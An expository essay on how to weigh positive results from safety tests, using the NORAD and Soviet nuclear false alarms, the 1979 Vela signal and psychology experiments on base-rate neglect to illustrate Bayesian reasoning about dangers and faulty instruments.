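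For safety tests, it is usually better to check a positive result with a separate instrument than to repeat the test with the same one. Bovens and Hartmann's first comparison favours a separate instrument if the test is more likely to work than not, or if its faults readily produce positives. An evaluator normally believes the first of the test she uses, and the faults that worry her are those that meet the second condition. But the separate instrument must not share the part that might be faulty. Police laboratories in three countries found the Phantom of Heilbronn's DNA, but their agreement meant little because the swabs were contaminated. Similarly, an AI developer who suspects that a model has seen a test's answers learns more from fresh questions than from a rerun.

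### Three nuclear false alarms

A separate source of evidence can also contradict a positive result. Suppose a second set of sensors would miss a large missile attack one time in 1,000. If those sensors detect nothing, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of about 1,000, however many missiles a faulty display shows. This applies only if the second set is working and the same fault doesn't affect its signals.

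Both conditions held in November 1979, when a test scenario appeared on NORAD's live display. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Brown's report on the incident. Within sixty seconds of the first alert, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, had noticed anomalies in data that reached them directly from the sensors. NORAD's display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars and the infrared satellites that watched for launches were working normally and detected none. Officers judged the threat spurious in less than six minutes, and nobody raised the alert level of the nuclear forces. Brown's report mentions no telephone calls to Brzezinski, and the story of those calls rests on Gates's recollection of what Brzezinski told him.

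NORAD then banned connecting the test computer to the main system without first warning everyone concerned. It later built a separate test site, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the incident, but the request failed for lack of funds, according to a document published by the National Security Archive.

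*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), is the fullest public account of the June 1980 alarms. On 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command falsely reported submarine-launched missiles. Officers there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones.

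Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were false, because the sensors had detected no missiles, the reported launches followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Someone with some knowledge of what a real attack would look like could recognize the last two problems without another sensor. The direct lines from the sensors bypassed NORAD's faulty communications equipment, but they carried data only from the satellites and from the radar built to detect submarine-launched missiles. All the other sensors reported through NORAD.

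Three days later, the alarm came again, and bomber crews again started their engines. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum written the same day, describes the new information as almost identical to that of 3 June. NORAD had been running its computers in the same configuration to find the error, and the same fault had recurred. Someone who treated the two alarms as independent would have been very worried by the second.

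Afterwards, NORAD stopped checking its lines with an attack message filled with zeros, and it installed a display of what it was sending to the other command posts. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. Under his new instructions, he would first compare NORAD's data with the sensor data in most conditions.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war, while GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements concern different steps. The checks prevented anything irrevocable, but the crews had started their engines before anyone completed the checks. The senators defended that precaution, since bombers have only minutes to escape an attack. They were less sure that the controllers, who seemed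 confused even after dismissing the data, would have recognised a real attack that began amid stray signals.

The public record of the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is thin and rests largely on participants' recollections, including the memoirs of General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded Soviet missile defences. A satellite warning system called Oko reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, suspected an error and waited for corroboration, but ground radars detected no missiles. He later explained that a real American attack would hardly have begun with only five. He reported a false alarm, and the Soviet Union launched nothing. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds at an unlucky angle to the satellites, so the five reported launches were not five independent warnings. Radar was a better check because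 sunlight on clouds does not produce a radar echo, though it could detect a missile only minutes after the satellites should have.

### Selection among many tests

Everything so far assumes that whoever weighs the positives knows about all the runs. If nothing is wrong and an evaluator runs N independent tests, the probability of at least one positive is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. With a false-positive rate f of 5%, this is 64% for twenty tests. Someone who repeats such a test until it comes out positive is more likely than not to succeed within fourteen runs. A reader can't tell how surprising a reported positive is without knowing how many tests the evaluator ran.

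How much the other results matter depends on what the tests were for. In the simplest case, one test for one danger is run twenty times. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a positive multiplies the odds of danger by 18, and each negative divides them by about 9.5. If the runs are independent, one positive and nineteen negatives are overwhelming evidence that the danger is absent. An evaluator who reports only the positive makes these results look like evidence of danger.

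Now suppose that the twenty tests look for twenty different forms of a danger, that at most one form is present, and that each form is equally likely beforehand. If we learn only that at least one test was positive, the likelihood ratio for the danger being present in some form is about 1.5. If we learn that exactly one test was positive, the ratio is 1, so the result doesn't change the probability that the danger is present, although it does change which form is most likely if it is.

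If instead the twenty tests concern unrelated dangers, and the evaluator reports every result, a positive for one danger keeps its full ratio of 18 because the other tests have no bearing on that danger. If all the dangers are absent, the batch will still produce about one false positive on average, and the low prior for each danger still matters.

A common remedy is to require a stronger result before each test counts as positive. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.25% per test brings the chance of any false alarm in twenty tests back to about 5%. This usually lowers sensitivity, which may be unacceptable when a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm. The remedy also doesn't help with a shared fault. If all twenty tests depend on one defective component, false alarms are rarer than the formula implies, but they occur together and look like confirmation.

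Sensitive instruments that operate all the time can produce frequent positives. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 missile-warning conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 at which officers evaluated detections of possible threats to North America, about one every four days. Only four events in that period led to the next level of conference: the false alarms of November 1979 and 3 June 1980, an old rocket body falling out of orbit, and a real launch of four Soviet missiles on a training exercise.

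## What a surprising positive result says about the test

If a smoke alarm goes off in a cold, empty kitchen, its owner has more reason to think there is a fire and more reason to think the alarm is broken. Any positive result bears on both beliefs. Bayes' rule updates them together, by amounts that depend on how surprising the result is.

Suppose an evaluator gives a danger a 1% chance and, separately, gives a 5% chance that her test is broken and always comes out positive. When the test works, its sensitivity is 0.9 and its false-positive rate is 0.02. In 100,000 such situations she would see 7,736 positive results:

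| Positive results | Test working | Test broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger present | 855 | 50 | 905 |
| No danger | 1,881 | 4,950 | 6,831 |
| Total | 2,736 | 5,000 | 7,736 |

Of the 7,736 positive results, 905 (about 12%) occur when the danger is present, and 5,000 (about 65%) occur when the test is broken. If she knew the test was working, only the first column would count, and the probability of danger would be 855 / 2,736, or about 31%.

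Her suspicion of the test rises so much because a working test comes out positive in fewer than 3% of cases, while a broken one always does. A positive is therefore about 35 times as likely from a broken test, which raises the odds that the test is broken from 1:19 to 1.8:1. If the prior for the danger were 50%, a positive would raise the chance that the test is broken only from 5% to 10%. The effect also depends on the type of fault. If a clinic swaps a patient's sample with one from another patient in the same population, a positive is as likely as it would have been without the swap, so it is no evidence that a swap occurred.

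Whether the test is broken is unrelated to the danger until the test comes back positive. After that, anything the evaluator learns about the test also changes the probability of danger. If a fault would last from one run to the next, she can check for one by running the test on a case she knows is harmless. A negative result means the test isn't broken, which raises the probability of danger from 12% to 31%. A positive result means the test is almost certainly broken, which lowers the probability to about 1.3%. Checking the test can therefore make the original alarm more worrying without any new observation of the danger.

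### How people revise their trust in a source

In the classic experiments on base rates, researchers tell participants exactly how accurate a test is, so participants have nothing to learn about its accuracy. The psychologist Stephen Dewitt and his colleagues instead gave participants a source's short track record and asked how one more ambiguous result should change their view of the source.

Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton (2018), in *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence*, told 255 people about two nations that were testing missiles. Nation X had succeeded in one attempt out of six, and nation Y in four out of six. Another missile then detonated successfully on their border, and nobody could tell which nation had launched it. Y is four times as likely as X to have launched it, but since either nation could have, the estimates of both nations' skill should rise.

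Dewitt, Fenton and colleagues (2020), in *Propensities and Second Order Uncertainty*, adapted a well-known puzzle about a hit-and-run accident for 131 participants. A partly legible number plate narrowed the search to ten taxis, nine green and one blue. A witness who had identified colours correctly in four trials out of five said that the taxi was blue. His statement should raise the chance that it was blue from 10% to about 31%. If it was blue, he has now been right five times out of six, and if it wasn't, four times out of six. Weighting these rates by 31% and 69% puts his accuracy at about 72%, down from 80%. People should therefore trust the witness less after his statement, even though it triples the probability of a blue taxi.

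In the third experiment of *Categorical Belief Updating Under Uncertainty* (Dewitt, Li and colleagues, 2021), 225 participants saw the records of two early-warning tests for cancer. The blood test's positives had been right six times out of seven, and the scan's negatives four times out of seven. (For some participants, the scan had the better record.) A new patient with a 50% chance of cancer then got a positive from the blood test and a negative from the scan. The probability of cancer should rise to 61%. Because the results conflict, trust in both the blood test's positives and the scan's negatives should fall until somebody finds out which result was right.

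| Problem | Correct change | Updated as if the likelier source was certain | Changed nothing | Updated in the correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | Both nations' skill rises | 34.7% raised only Y | 20.8% | 13.9% raised both equally, 12.5% raised both but Y more |
| Taxi | Witness's accuracy falls | 22.9% raised it | 55.7% | 21.4% lowered it |
| Two cancer tests | Trust in both falls | 33.3% raised the better test and lowered the other | 32.4% | 6 people lowered both |

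The missile figures are for the group that did not answer an extra question about who had launched the missile. Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton count an equal rise as correct and a larger rise for Y as an error. An equal rise is correct for the record in their published model, where X had succeeded twice. But for the record that participants saw, the same method gives a rise of 2.4 percentage points for X and 3.0 for Y, so the answer of the 12.5% who raised Y more is defensible. The taxi figures, by contrast, overstate how well participants reasoned, because nearly half of those who lowered their estimate of the witness's accuracy said they had simply assumed the taxi was green.

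Most people who jumped to a conclusion had judged the odds about right. In one version of the missile problem, participants first gave the probability that Y was responsible. Their average was 78%, close to the correct 80%, but roughly a third of those who gave such probabilities went on to credit Y with the whole success. In the cancer problem, those who raised their estimate of the better test and those who changed nothing were both about 75% sure that it was right this time. The first group thought they needed to be about 76% sure before raising their estimate, and the second about 84%. Dewitt and colleagues conclude that both groups saw a choice between acting as if they knew the answer and acting as if they had learned nothing.

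Leaving the estimate unchanged is often the smaller mistake. In the cancer problem, the conflict should lower the probability that a future positive blood test is correct only slightly, from about 72% to 70%. Of the 73 people who made no change, 14 said the effect was negligible, which is a fair answer, but 44 said it was wrong to revise anything until they knew whether the patient had cancer.

Raising one's trust in the witness is worse because the reasoning is circular. His record is the only reason to believe him this time, and believing him then improves his record. One participant explained that the witness "got another car right so it is 5/6." Dewitt and colleagues point out that a source that is lucky in a few early trials could become more and more trusted without anyone checking any more of its claims.

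The same habit can produce complacency. In the example with the possibly broken test, a fault is the most likely explanation for the positive result. Someone who treats the fault as certain will put the probability of danger back at 1%, when it should be 12%. It is less clear whether professional evaluators do this, because all three studies used paid online volunteers and asked mainly for the direction of each change.

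### Blaming the test for an unwelcome alarm

Anyone who dislikes a result can claim that the test is faulty, and the arithmetic above may seem to encourage this, because the less likely someone thinks the danger is, the more readily they should suspect the test. Below, three people who differ only in their priors interpret the same positive result from the same test.

| Prior probability of danger | Danger after a positive | Test broken after a positive |
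|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.13% | 72% |
| 1% | 12% | 65% |
| 50% | 93% | 10% |

The first and third people agreed beforehand that the test had a 5% chance of being broken. They disagree sharply about that chance after the result, though neither has made a mistake.

All three must still multiply their odds of danger by the same factor, about 13, which is the likelihood ratio of a positive once the 5% is included. A positive can't make the danger less probable as long as a working test is positive more often when the danger is present than when it is absent, and a broken test is positive at least as often with the danger as without it. A sceptic who still puts the probability of danger at 0.01% after the alarm has made an error, even though he is right that the test is probably broken. If four tests of this quality, whose faults are independent, all come out positive, his probability of danger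 should rise to about 75%.

Someone who counts the same surprise twice will discount a positive result too much. A sceptic might see the positive, conclude that the test has a 65% chance of being broken, and then use that figure to weigh the same result. The likelihood ratio would then be only about 1.5, and a prior of 1% would rise to 1.5% instead of 12%. But the 65% came from the positive result, in the same calculation that produced the 12%, so the 12% already accounts for the chance that the test is broken. The sceptic may use the 65% for the test's next result on an unrelated danger, because that result is new evidence.

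Believers can make the opposite mistake. Someone who has moved to a 12% chance of danger may then use that figure to judge the test, which makes the positive result less surprising. Starting again from a 5% chance of a fault, she would put the probability that the test is broken at 30% when it should be 65%. Each side can keep repeating its mistake and become more confident without any new evidence.

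Evaluators can prevent both errors by setting the misfire probability before they run the test. If they agree on 5% and write down their reasons, they settle the likelihood ratio of a positive before anyone knows whether the result will be welcome. They can also check the figure later. If they blame faults for 30 positives in 100 separate tests, either 5% was far too low or some of those positives were real. The figure should allow for faults that nobody has thought of, since one of them may be the fault that occurs.

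An evaluator who estimated the chance of a misfire in advance may raise that estimate later if she finds further evidence about the test, such as a log showing that someone loaded a training exercise, or a failure on a known harmless case. The surprising result alone does not justify raising the estimate, because the low prior already accounts for how improbable the danger was.

### The Vela signal of 22 September 1979

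Sometimes the facts about the instrument are in dispute. On 22 September 1979, the American satellite Vela 6911 detected a double flash somewhere in a region 3,000 miles across that included the southern tip of Africa and parts of the South Atlantic and Indian Oceans. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a short, intense flash, dims while its shock front is opaque, and then brightens again for about 100 times as long as the first flash. According to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006), Vela satellites had detected 41 earlier double flashes, and later data had confirmed that every one was a nuclear explosion. Suspicion fell on South Africa and Israel, acting separately or together.

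Most of the impressive record of 41 out of 41 came from years when France and China were openly testing bombs in the atmosphere. A secret test in the far south was much less likely to begin with. Aircraft searching for radioactive debris found none, and two other satellites with partly overlapping views detected no flash, though cloud or an explosion outside their view could account for that.

President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, convened a panel of eight scientists under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A White House memorandum of 9 November, *Evening Report* (1979), describes the panel as already "somewhat skeptical", partly because the satellites had recorded non-nuclear signals that resembled nuclear ones in some key respects. These unexplained signals, about a hundred in all, became known as the Vela zoo.

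The panel's main doubt came from comparing the satellite's two light sensors. One was more sensitive than the other, but their readings should be related in the same way for any distant flash. The panel plotted one sensor's readings against the other's for twelve earlier explosions recorded by Vela 6911, and the points for each fell along a narrow path. The 1979 signal followed this path during its first pulse but not its second. Two sensors 30 centimetres apart should get the same view of an explosion 110,000 kilometres away, but not of a small object close to the satellite. The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors.

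In May 1980 the panel reported that it could not compute the likelihood of an explosion but that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion". Press (1980), in *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion*, predicted that the controversy would continue. He said that if the system had failed, it had "failed safe" by giving a false alarm instead of missing an explosion. He wanted detection thresholds kept low enough to allow occasional false alarms.

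In *More from a Ruina-panel Member*, the physicist Richard Garwin (2019) recalls that when the CIA first asked him, he said it was too soon to tell but that he would bet two to one on an explosion. He gave up that bet after seeing the zoo events and the plot of the two sensors. He also reproduces a 1980 report in which an unnamed panel member said that the group had moved from 4 to 1 in favour of an explosion to 4 to 1 against. Such a shift requires evidence that is 16 times as probable without an explosion as with one. Whether or not the evidence was that strong, it was of a legitimate kind, because the panel had studied the instrument's past behaviour instead of just declaring a secret test too implausible to believe.

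Many government scientists disagreed. Reports from the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Sandia, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the contractor Mission Research all favoured a nuclear explosion as the explanation. A senior intelligence official called the panel's study a "whitewash" influenced by politics, according to the National Security Archive (2016). Garwin says he saw no sign of pressure and that the members he knew well would have resigned rather than slant their findings.

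The DIA calculated that the chance of a single meteoroid producing the signal was less than one in 100 billion. Even if this is right, it rules out only one mechanism. The relevant probability is the chance of any non-nuclear cause producing such a signal, including causes nobody has identified, and the zoo consisted of unexplained signals.

Wright and De Geer (2017), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, tried to estimate this rate from a sample of 83 zoo events over 22.8 sensor-years. Of these, 39 were no brighter than the upper end of a range around the 1979 signal's intensity, and three lasted more than 100 milliseconds. If these features are independent, about 1.7% of zoo events have both. Wright and De Geer conclude that one such event would occur in every 5,000, or almost 1,400 sensor-years. This appears to be a mistake, because 1.7% is one event in 59. At the sample's pace, such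 an event would occur about once every 16 sensor-years, which is not rare.

Their stronger point is that the zoo contained no good match for the signal's shape. As far as the published records show, no zoo event had produced a double flash with the right timing and brightness on both sensors, and the two sensors usually disagreed much more than they did in 1979. But 83 events without a match are a short record, and someone who began with no opinion about the rate should still expect about one zoo event in 85 to look nuclear. Justifying a much lower figure requires physical reasons.

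Wright and De Geer give several reasons to doubt that debris from a meteoroid impact caused the signal. The satellite had 26 sides, 24 of them covered in solar panels, and its light sensors were on the side facing the Earth. Only an impact on one of the six panels adjoining that side could have sent debris promptly into view. Most debris from a brittle solar panel flies off at right angles to the surface, in this case away from the sensors. An impact also throws out hundreds or thousands of particles, and there is no obvious way they would sort themselves into two separate pulses. The panel had supported its theory with data from a meteoroid detector on the Pioneer 10 space probe, but nobody could explain those readings either. Wright and De Geer say that using each set of unexplained signals to support the other "bordered on being circular".

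They attribute the mismatch between the sensors to the ageing satellite. Once a flash had triggered the sensors, they stopped correcting for background light, which then distorted the rest of the recording. In confirmed explosions the distortion typically began after about 100 milliseconds, and the panel had cut off the twelve earlier recordings at that point. But in tests after the incident it sometimes began within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and once after only 2, early enough to affect the second pulse. The panel's comparison was also out of date. From July 1972 to March 1978, a memory fault had wiped out the later part of every recording of an explosion, so the satellite's last complete recording of one dated from June 1972.

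The panel thought that something near the satellite had produced a signal like an explosion's, while Wright and De Geer think that a defect in the satellite distorted the light from a real explosion. Their evidence for the defect comes from tests independent of the 1979 signal, which makes their explanation of the mismatch credible. However, none of those tests involved a nuclear explosion, and laser calibrations had shown both sensors working normally.

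Evidence independent of the satellite could do more to settle the matter. A professor who studied sheep thyroids found iodine-131, a product of nuclear fission, in sheep slaughtered in Melbourne in November 1979. De Geer and Wright (2018), in the companion article to *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, argue that the sheep could have grazed under the fallout from a small nuclear test in the southern Indian Ocean. They also cite underwater sounds that appear to match the flash in time and place. They regard the iodine, the sounds and the flash together as a strong indicator of a nuclear explosion.

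Independent traces of this sort are what the panel lacked, but investigators had looked for them almost everywhere, and a wide search turns up coincidences. The DIA put the chance that an unusual disturbance in the upper atmosphere would occur at the right moment at no more than 2%. If each of twenty unrelated data sets has a 2% chance of containing a coincidence, the chance of finding at least one is 33%. Garwin complained that the agency's representative would have counted any data, for or against, as support for an explosion.

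The underwater sounds are the most promising evidence and the hardest to assess. The Naval Research Laboratory analysed them in a report of about 300 pages that was still classified when Garwin wrote in 2019. He thought the details could be definitive and praised Wright and De Geer's work, but he still considered an explosion unlikely, subject to new evidence. According to Cohen and Burr's *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, American government agencies never agreed on what caused the flash.

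## How people judge positive results, measured against Bayes' rule

The scientists who argued over the Vela signal had no agreed prior or error rates, so neither side could prove the other had reasoned badly. Psychologists avoid this problem by giving people all the numbers and comparing their answers with the result from Bayes' rule. Most people, including physicians, get the answer badly wrong.

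### The classic findings

In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 20 students, 20 junior doctors and 20 senior physicians at Harvard Medical School's teaching hospitals this question: if a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%, what is the chance that a person who tests positive has the disease, assuming you know nothing about their symptoms? Even if the test never misses a case, the answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer. The most common answer, given by 27 people, was 95%.

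Eddy's figure of 70 to 80% for the mammography problem came from an informal survey of physicians, but later experiments produced the same mistake.

The usual explanation, which goes back to psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, is base-rate neglect, in which people give the prior too little weight. Mandel compares it with the inverse fallacy, confusing the chance of a positive result given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive result. In Eddy's problem, ignoring the base rate would give an answer of 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.096), or 89%, while the inverse fallacy would give 80%, which is closer to the physicians' answers.

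The Harvard question can't distinguish between these explanations. A person who ignores the base rate and assumes perfect sensitivity gets 1 / 1.05, or about 95%. A person also gets 95% by taking a 5% false-positive rate to mean that 5% of positive results are false.

### Natural frequencies

*Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* (2015) reviews ways to improve these answers and focuses most on stating problems in natural frequencies instead of probabilities. Natural frequencies are counts of cases. For example, out of every 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and 95 without it test positive. In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students fifteen problems in both formats. The students solved 16% correctly with probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies.

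The average gain in later work is smaller. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, combined 90 comparisons from 30 papers and confirmed that natural frequencies help, though less so when both versions of a problem include a diagram. Their full analysis, published in 2017, put average performance at 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, so about three in four people still got the wrong answer with natural frequencies. In a paper in Mandel, Navarrete and colleagues' *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2019), Weber, Binder and Krauss attribute this failure to a "frequency phobia", in which many people convert the counts back into probabilities and then fail to solve the problem.

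Whoever prepares the counts has already multiplied the base rate by the error rates, so the reader only has to divide 8 by 103. This is a good reason to use counts when explaining a positive result to other people. But the gain from using counts doesn't show that people have learned to weigh the base rate, and it is weaker evidence of how they reason when nobody has done the multiplication for them.

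### Naming the cause of a false positive

In experiments published in 2007, Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT changed the explanation given for false positives while keeping the probabilities the same. Krynski's *The Role of Temporal Factors and Prior Knowledge in Causal Learning* (2006) gives the exact counts.

In the first experiment, airport passengers and MIT students read one of two versions of the mammography problem. In both, 2% of women have breast cancer, and most women with cancer test positive. One version said that a woman without cancer has a 6% chance of a positive result. The other said that about 6% of women without cancer have a harmless cyst, which looks like a tumour on the X-ray and so causes a positive result. In both versions, the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer is about 25%. Of the 76 people given only the error rate, 16 (21%) answered correctly,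 and 19 (25%) gave answers of 69% or more, which Krynski counts as base-rate neglect. Of the 79 people told about the cyst, 31 (39%) answered correctly, and 3 (4%) showed base-rate neglect.

Krynski proposes that people reason with a causal model, a mental picture of what causes what. They work out the causes, attach the stated numbers to them, and then calculate. People easily attach the 2% to cancer. They also expect a positive mammogram to have a cause, but the problem doesn't supply one for the 6%, so they guess what to do with that number. Mentioning a cyst gives them a cause to attach it to. Sloman (2003), in *Causal Models can be Used to Predict Base-Rate Neglect*, had already applied causal models to people's answers in the taxi problem.

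Most of the answers that Krynski counted as base-rate neglect were exactly 94%, which would be right if 6% of positive results were wrong. On this reading, people mistake the false-positive rate for the share of positive results that are wrong, and so leave the base rate out of the calculation. The false positive fallacy in DNA laboratories is the same confusion.

The cyst version was also more vivid, which might have made people read it more carefully. For a second experiment, with 59 MIT undergraduates, Krynski removed the description of how cysts show up on an X-ray. Both versions said that 1% of women had cancer and that 80% of those tested positive. One added that 15% of women without cancer tested positive. The other added that 30% of women had a benign cyst and that half of these tested positive. Four of 29 students gave the correct answer, 5.1%, with the bare error rate, and 11 of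 30 did with the cyst. In a third experiment, with 60 students and more closely matched wording, participants again did better with the cyst version, although they found its figures no more believable.

Krynski goes further and proposes the causal calculation as a better standard of rationality than the usual one. This claim is harder to accept. McNair and Feeney (2014), in *When does information about causal structure improve statistical reasoning?*, point out that the simple causal formula counts positives from other causes among all women, including those who have cancer. The two formulas therefore agree only when the danger is rare. If 20% of women had cancer, with the other figures unchanged, the usual formula would give 57% and the causal one 52%.

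### How large the benefit is

McNair and Feeney found a smaller benefit among people they recruited around Queen's University Belfast. In their first experiment, 64 people each solved eight problems stated in natural frequencies while remembering a pattern of dots. Naming a cause roughly halved base-rate neglect but did not produce more correct answers. In a second experiment, without the dots, it reduced base-rate neglect and produced more correct answers. The third experiment, with 126 people, included a direct replication of Krynski's second, using the same mammography problem and scoring. Very few participants gave the exact answer, and naming a cause made no significant difference. It did help on three other problems, where answers within 5% counted as correct.

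Hayes, Newell and Hawkins (2013), in *Causal model and sampling approaches to reducing base rate neglect*, gave the problem from Krynski's second experiment to 100 undergraduates. Mentioning the cyst reduced base-rate neglect but not the number of wrong answers. When participants then chose from four possible answers, those who had read about the cyst were right more often.

| Experiment | Correct, bare error rate | Correct, named cause | Base-rate neglect, bare error rate | Base-rate neglect, named cause |
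|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krynski, first experiment | 21% | 39% | 25% | 4% |
| Krynski, second experiment | 14% | 37% | 24% | 3% |
| McNair and Feeney, second experiment (written answers) | 11% | 24% | 66% | 41% |
| McNair and Feeney, third experiment (three other problems) | 10% | 22% | 52% | 28% |
| Hayes and colleagues (2013) | 12% overall | 12% overall | 44% | 24% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the problems and scoring differ. But in every row, naming a cause made gross overestimates less common, while its effect on correct answers was less reliable. Hayes, Ngo and colleagues (2018), in *Causal explanation improves judgment under uncertainty, but rarely in a Bayesian way*, likewise found no increase in correct solutions in their first two experiments. For many safety decisions, avoiding gross overestimates matters more than getting the exact answer. When the correct answer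 is 5%, someone who answers 10% will often choose the same action as someone who answers 5%, but someone who answers 80% often won't.

McNair and Feeney suggest that the benefit may depend on ability, since MIT students are unusually good with numbers and other studies have found that natural frequencies mainly help people with strong numerical skills. This may be partly right, but half the participants in Krynski's first experiment were airport passengers, and their answers did not differ significantly from the students'. The problem in that experiment was also easier, because participants were told only that "most" women with cancer test positive. Being able to do the harder arithmetic may matter more than being able to understand the cause.

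Hayes and colleagues also tested a simpler approach in 2013. Half of their participants could click a button to draw simulated women with positive mammograms and see whether each had cancer. They drew 17 on average, and their mean error fell from 40 percentage points to 26. In a follow-up, other students saw only a tally of such draws, and their mean error was 17 points. Because every woman in the sample had tested positive, the share with cancer was a direct estimate of the probability participants were asked to judge, although Hayes and colleagues describe the draws as information about the base rate. The experiment shows that people can use a record of how past alarms turned out. An organisation that keeps such a record can spare its staff much of the calculation, if new alarms resemble the old ones.

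### Why a named cause helps

People may not think of other explanations for a positive result until somebody mentions one. Hayes, Hawkins and Newell (2015), in *Why do people fail to consider alternative hypotheses in judgments under uncertainty?*, asked 900 people to imagine they were doctors and pick the facts they needed to diagnose an invented disease in a patient with a red rash. When the instructions mentioned no other disease, 41% asked for any information about an alternative. A general warning that several diseases could cause the rash made almost no difference (42%), but naming a second invented disease raised the figure to 71%.

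The improvement came with less attention to the prior. Only 19% of the people who read about a second disease asked how common Buragamo was, compared with 32% of the others. If the same holds for safety tests, a reminder that any test can be wrong will do little, and people who focus on a specific suspected fault may give less attention to the prior.

In a second experiment, Hayes and colleagues stated how often the rash occurred with and without Buragamo, and participants' revised estimates were then consistent with Bayesian principles. This suggests that people could use information about the alternative but mostly failed to look for it. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports less neglect. Its participants, including medical professionals judging psychiatric cases, overlooked alternative causes when predicting an effect from a cause but not when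 reasoning from an effect back to its cause. Perhaps they could think of alternatives themselves, which nobody can do for an invented disease.

In *Effects of causal structure and evidential impact on probabilistic reasoning*, Konuk, Navarre and Mascarenhas (2024) argue that the benign cyst supplies both a cause and a rival hypothesis that a positive result strongly supports. In Krynski's second experiment, a positive mammogram lowers the probability that a woman has no cancer from 99% to 95%, but raises the probability that she has a cyst from 30% to about 95%. People may respond to how far the evidence shifts a belief, which Konuk and colleagues call its evidential impact, instead of working out how probable the belief should be afterward.

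To separate the two, they wrote a story about a Mesopotamian village that selects 100 men for a parade and then makes 50 of them leaders, who wear red masks. The 352 participants included in the analysis judged how likely it was that a masked man was a youth and not an elder. In every version, 30 of the leaders were youths and 20 were elders, so the answer is 60%. The versions differed in how this came about:

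| | Youths among the 100 men (base rate) | Youths who became leaders | Elders who became leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate favours youths | 70 | 43% | 66% |
| Evidence favours youths | 40 | 75% | 33% |

Each selection depended either on something connected with age or on luck. In one version of the second selection, the men had to plant a dart in a bull's back. In another, a bull ran loose among their staffs and trampled some of them.

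Participants gave the masked man a higher chance of being a youth when the evidence favoured youths than when the base rate did, so they put too much weight on the evidence. Giving the base rate a cause did not significantly improve accuracy, although Krynski's account implies that people should use the base rate properly once it has one. Giving the evidence a cause made the answers worse, because people then relied on it even more. Participants' answers were also closer to their own estimates of the second selection's odds than to the posteriors Bayes' rule gives for their own figures.

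This is good evidence against the view that people reason correctly once the causes are clear. It is less informative about the cyst, because no version of the story explained why the evidence might mislead. Giving a cause for a false alarm draws attention to an innocent explanation, while giving a cause for the evidence makes it more persuasive, so there is no reason to expect both to have the same effect.

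Knowing what causes false positives also affects how people interpret repeated results. Hayes, Hawkins and colleagues (2014), in *The role of causal models in multiple judgments under uncertainty*, found that participants' estimates stayed more stable over several observations when they knew the cause. Participants treated unexplained false positives as random. Both responses make sense for repeat mammograms of one woman, since a cyst will show up again and a random error probably won't. But people who see only an error rate may assume that errors are random when the tests share a fault.

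### Physicians using their own estimates

All the problems above supply figures that participants may not believe. Rottman (2016), in *Physician Bayesian updating from personal beliefs about the base rate*, asked 214 physicians for their own estimates. They read three descriptions of a 53-year-old woman with bowel symptoms, each more suggestive of colorectal cancer than the last, and gave average priors of 10%, 29% and 53%. For each description, they then judged the probability of cancer after a positive and after a negative result on each of four tests. They also estimated each test's sensitivity and false-positive rate afterward, so Rottman could compare every judgment with the posterior that Bayes' rule gives from that physician's own estimates.

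The comparison used the odds form of Bayes' rule in logarithms, which turns the multiplication into a sum:

log posterior odds = b₀ + b₁ × log likelihood ratio + b₂ × log prior odds

A perfect reasoner has b₀ = 0 and b₁ = b₂ = 1. After positive results, the physicians' average values were 0.52 for b₀, 0.83 for b₁ and 0.66 for b₂. They used both their priors and their beliefs about the test, but gave each not quite enough weight. They also added a fixed amount for any positive result, whatever they thought of the test.

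The table applies this to two of the tests, using a prior of 10% and the physicians' median error rates. It assumes the logarithms are natural and ignores a small interaction that Rottman also found.

| Test | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Bayes' rule | Average physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stool blood test | 70% | 25% | 24% | 48% |
| Colonoscopy | 91% | 10% | 50% | 71% |

These errors are sizeable but much smaller than those in Eddy's survey. In an earlier experiment, where participants also used their own beliefs, the weight on the prior was only 0.03. Rottman suggests that the difference is probably because the physicians used their own priors, were experts, and stated each prior before judging the test result. Evaluators can easily state their priors first too.

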